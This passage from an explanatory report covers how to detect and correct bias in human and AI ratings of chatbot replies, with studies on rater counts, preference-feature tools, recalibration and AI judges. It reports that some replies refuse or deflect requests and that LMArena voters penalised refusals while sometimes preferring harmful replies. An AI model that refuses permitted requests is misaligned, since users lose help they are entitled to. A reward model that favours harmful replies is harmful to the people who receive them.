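| Effusive | 6 | 7 |
| A new reply | 5 | 5 |

Both groups give the new reply a 5, but they disagree about how warm it is. Group 1 puts it halfway between the ordinary and effusive replies, while group 2 thinks it is exactly as warm as the ordinary one.

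The method depends on two assumptions. People must use the scale the same way for the test replies as for everything else, and both groups must notice the same things in the test replies. If group 2 comes from a country where using first names is a sign of warmth, and the effusive reply uses the reader's first name, the groups are not rating the same thing. Aligning the marks also doesn't show how much each group values warmth. Group 1 might find the new reply warmer than ordinary and like it less for that reason. And if both groups share a bias, such as counting exclamation marks as warmth, the test replies won't reveal it.

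A related test looks for individual questions that work differently across groups, which psychologists call *differential item functioning*. It estimates the general difference between the groups from all the questions, then flags any question where the gap is much larger or smaller. Suppose French and Brazilian raters both judge 40 pairs of replies. Their votes differ by a couple of percentage points on 36 pairs, but by 30 points on the other four, each a choice between an informative reply and a comforting one. The test flags those four, and the company can ask raters what they took "helpful" to mean. But if all 40 pairs had been of this kind, the test would treat the 30-point gap as the general difference and flag nothing.

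Sachdeva and Boudol applied the idea to models acting as raters. They used comments that people had already placed on a scale of hatefulness, and tested whether each model was stricter or more lenient about comments aimed at particular groups than its general severity would predict. They found statistically significant differences in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group. All nine models were stricter on comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted. With up to 5,990 comments, even small differences can be statistically significant, so the count shows how common the differences are but not how large. The test also used the human scale as its standard, so it can't show whether the people or the models judged these comments better.

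### How many raters an item needs

Most preference pairs get one label, and researchers disagree about whether that is enough. The most detailed study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025; Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research; published by the AAAI conference in March 2026), examines how to divide a fixed number of labels between items and judges when comparing two models. With 1,000 labels, a company could have one person judge each of 1,000 items, or 20 people judge each of 50.

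The researchers ran a simulation fitted to five sets of real labels on toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and tweets about jobs. In each run, the program draws human labels for a set of items. Model A's answers come from the same distribution as the human labels, and model B's come from that distribution mixed with noise, so A is better by design. The program then checks whether a statistical test shows that A is better. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of total labels (100 to 50,000) and raters per item (1 to 500).

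The table gives the smallest budget needed to reliably identify the better model when 30% of B's answers were noise, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget. "Majority vote" scores a model by how often its most common answer matches people's most common answer. "Full spread" scores it by how closely the proportions of its answers match the proportions of people's answers.

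| Labels | Majority vote: total labels | Majority vote: raters per item | Full spread: total labels | Full spread: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive language, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, first question | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, third question | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

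One or two raters per item were usually best for majority votes, but far more were best for capturing the full spread of opinion, usually at a lower total cost. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the advice as often using more than ten raters per item, with about 1,000 labels in all.

The very high numbers of raters per item need caution because they leave so few items. A budget of 500 labels with 80 raters per item covers about six conversations, and 250 labels with 240 raters covers about one tweet. That can work in the simulation because noise damages model B's answers to every item. A real assistant might be worse only when users are grieving, and six conversations would probably miss that. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't try other kinds of noise or test their advice on newly collected labels. Their results also depend on the statistic used.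 Ten or fewer raters per item were best when they looked for the narrowest margin of error on the full-spread score instead of the clearest test result.

Other studies reached different conclusions about how many ratings to collect per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that as many as 100 responses per item could be worthwhile on a fixed budget. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because ranking systems by average quality is closer to the majority-vote case, where extra raters helped little.

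The simulation in *Forest vs Tree* also treated each label as coming from a new person, but one rater usually labels many items and brings the same habits to each. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled real labels while keeping each rater's labels together. For toxic comments, the number of labels needed to identify the better model by majority vote rose from 500 to 2,500. The method needs a persistent identifier for each rater, which most datasets lack.

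All of these studies are about testing finished models, so they don't show how many labels per pair would produce the best reward model. Adding raters from the same pool doesn't remove a bias that the pool shares, but collecting several labels per pair can show where raters disagree. With only one label per pair, a pair that splits raters 55 to 45 looks the same as one that splits them 95 to 5.

### Finding what raters reward

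The methods so far require new labels or good records, but newer tools work on existing preference datasets. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes one that doesn't require researchers to guess in advance which biases to look for. The tool turns the two replies in each pair into embeddings and subtracts one from the other. A small neural network then learns to represent each difference using about four of 32 features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis", and another model checks the description on 300 further pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a reply's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

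The researchers applied this to seven datasets, leaving out questions with a correct answer, such as maths and coding.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 labels | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 points |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| PRISM | Gives a definite opinion instead of staying neutral | −8 |
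| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| Community Alignment | Stresses sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Gives a definite, unqualified answer | +8 |

These effects are large compared with others in this subject. Juzek and Ward's experiment, for example, found a preference for overused words only 2.4 points above an even split. The datasets also conflict. LMArena's voters penalised refusals, often preferring toxic replies, while Anthropic's raters penalised replies that went along with violent or illegal requests. A developer who combines the two datasets is therefore training on opposing conventions.

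The features captured much, but not all, of why raters chose as they did. They predicted choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.766 for a full reward model. Some raters in the Community Alignment data had written down their reasons. An AI judge matched 60% of those reasons to at least one of the response pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

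Other tools also summarise what raters prefer. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses a dataset into a short list of written principles, which can reveal raters' biases. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) found that Anthropic's raters favoured educational content and clearly separated sections. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) reports that 21 categories of preference cover more than 90% of choices. In its test, 50 people picked "other reason" only about 8% of the time.

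These tools can't find a preference if the replies gave raters no chance to express it. Movva and colleagues found that replies in PRISM differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while replies in Community Alignment differed in content and values because the researchers had prompted for diversity. The features these tools find are also only correlated with raters' choices. Replies with headings might win because they are better organised, or because stronger models use headings. A cleaner test is to change one feature and keep the rest of the reply the same. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave open reward models the same sentence with and without "rather than", and the models scored the version with it higher, so the phrase itself raised the score, at least in these models. A company could test its raters with similar edited pairs.

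After a tool finds a feature, researchers still have to judge whether it is a bias. Movva and colleagues made that judgement about refusals when they relabelled the LMArena examples in which voters had preferred harmful replies. The resulting model scored 37% better on a safety test with no loss in general performance, but the relabelling replaced the voters' standard with the researchers'. Few people would object to that for toxic replies, though more might if a developer did the same with sustainability.

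For such cases the researchers suggest personalisation. They used a few examples from each rater to learn individual weights for selected features, which improved predictions of that rater's other choices. A user could then get paragraphs instead of bullet points without also getting replies that flatter their politics. In *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro similarly argue that designers of search engines and recommendation systems should measure bias, disclose it and let users adjust for it, because removing it silently can mislead people about the world.

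### Balanced designs and rater terms

Preventing a bias is usually better than estimating it later. Besides shuffling the queues and the sides on which replies appear, a company can put old and new models' replies in the same sessions, so that a festival or evening tiredness affects the ratings of both alike. Draws, Rieger and colleagues, also in the CSCW workshop proceedings, offer a 12-point checklist for people who design labelling tasks. Its questions include whether raters can see other people's verdicts, whether some items stand out for irrelevant reasons and whether the pay gives raters a motive to favour certain answers.

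A balanced design removes position bias without imposing another standard, because no one has to decide which answer is right. It is also cheap, except that a company must pay again for labels on old replies. It does not remove bias caused by features of the text itself, such as length or a familiar style.

Including a statistical term for each rater removes differences in severity after the fact. This requires good records, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that rater identifiers are unreliable in the datasets available for study and that task assignment logs are often missing. The terms are most useful for scores out of seven because, like Raj's correction, they don't change which of two replies a rater prefers. They also replace each rater's standard with the pool's average.

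### Recalibration and rubrics

Recalibration converts one judge's marks to another judge's scale, using items that both have marked. Sunkavalli tested it on AI judges and found that 30 to 100 essays with human marks were enough to remove most of the error that the method could correct. In the worst case, the share of wrongful fails at a pass mark dropped from 56% to 10%. A change of model version had made the scores of one group of essays appear to fall by 133 points, and recalibration reduced the fall to 0.1 points. Recalibration shifts or stretches the whole scale, so it didn't remove disagreements about particular essays.

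Recalibration always replaces one standard with another. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, the new standard came from websites that correct practice essays, with no record of who gave each mark. If those markers shared a bias, the recalibrated judges also have it. Preference labels are harder to recalibrate because shifting both replies' scores equally doesn't change which one is preferred, so the developer would have to know how much each feature, such as length, ought to count.

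Raters' written explanations can help put their labels on a common scale. *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) gave GPT-4 each rater's label and explanation, and asked for a score from 0 to 100 based on a rubric. The new scores were close to those experts gave using the same rubric. Different raters' scores didn't correlate any better than before, so the method probably corrected how raters used the scale but left their disagreements in place. Raters have to write a sentence or two per label, and the rubric becomes the standard for what each score means.

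A rubric used during labelling has the same effect earlier. It can stop raters from interpreting "helpful" in three different ways, and it can raise agreement sharply, as the detailed guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment. But it can't reveal a bias shared by the people who wrote it, and labels made with it record less of what the raters themselves prefer.

Dividing a judgement into parts introduces another problem, the *halo effect*. A rater who likes a reply overall tends to give it higher marks on every quality, so a warm reply may get extra points for accuracy. Sunkavalli found that the halo effect in AI judges' marks was about half as large when each quality had a separate request. People could similarly mark all the replies for accuracy first and for warmth on another day, but they would have to read everything twice.

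### AI judges

An AI judge is cheap and doesn't get tired, so its answers vary little over the day. It can also judge every pair in both orders without remembering its first judgment. These are advantages if a company's main problem is random error from rushed raters.

It is much more doubtful that AI judges are less biased than people. On the English essays in Sunkavalli's study, two trained human raters differed in severity by about 1% of the scale, while the AI judges were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Averaging repeated marks from the same judge made the result more stable but no more accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, a second trained rater's marks were closer to the first rater's than the AI judges' marks were. Sachdeva and Boudol placed nine models on a scale set by human raters, and every model was more likely than the median person to call a comment hateful.

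The order of questions affects AI judges as it does people. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the ten questions, four of the nine models became significantly stricter. The odds that GPT-OSS 120B would move up one step towards "more hateful" fell by almost half. These were the four least capable models, so stronger judges may be less affected. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) notes that AI judges may also mark the same reply differently depending on which examples they have seen. It proposes deliberately anchoring the judge by showing it one scored example before each item. Because the judge scores the example itself, this can make its marks more consistent but not more correct.

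AI judges can also drift suddenly. In Sunkavalli's study, all five version changes shifted the judge's severity, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. One provider withdrew a model after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it could mark the English ones. A company that uses a hosted model as its fixed reference therefore needs a frozen set of examples to check it, and would be safer with a model whose weights it holds.

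A deeper problem is that most AI judges were themselves trained on preferences, some from people and some from other AI models. The reward models that favoured "rather than" learned to do so from preference data. If a company replaces its raters with such a judge, earlier raters' habits can stay in the labels, and the company loses the people who might have started to find the phrase annoying and could have said so.
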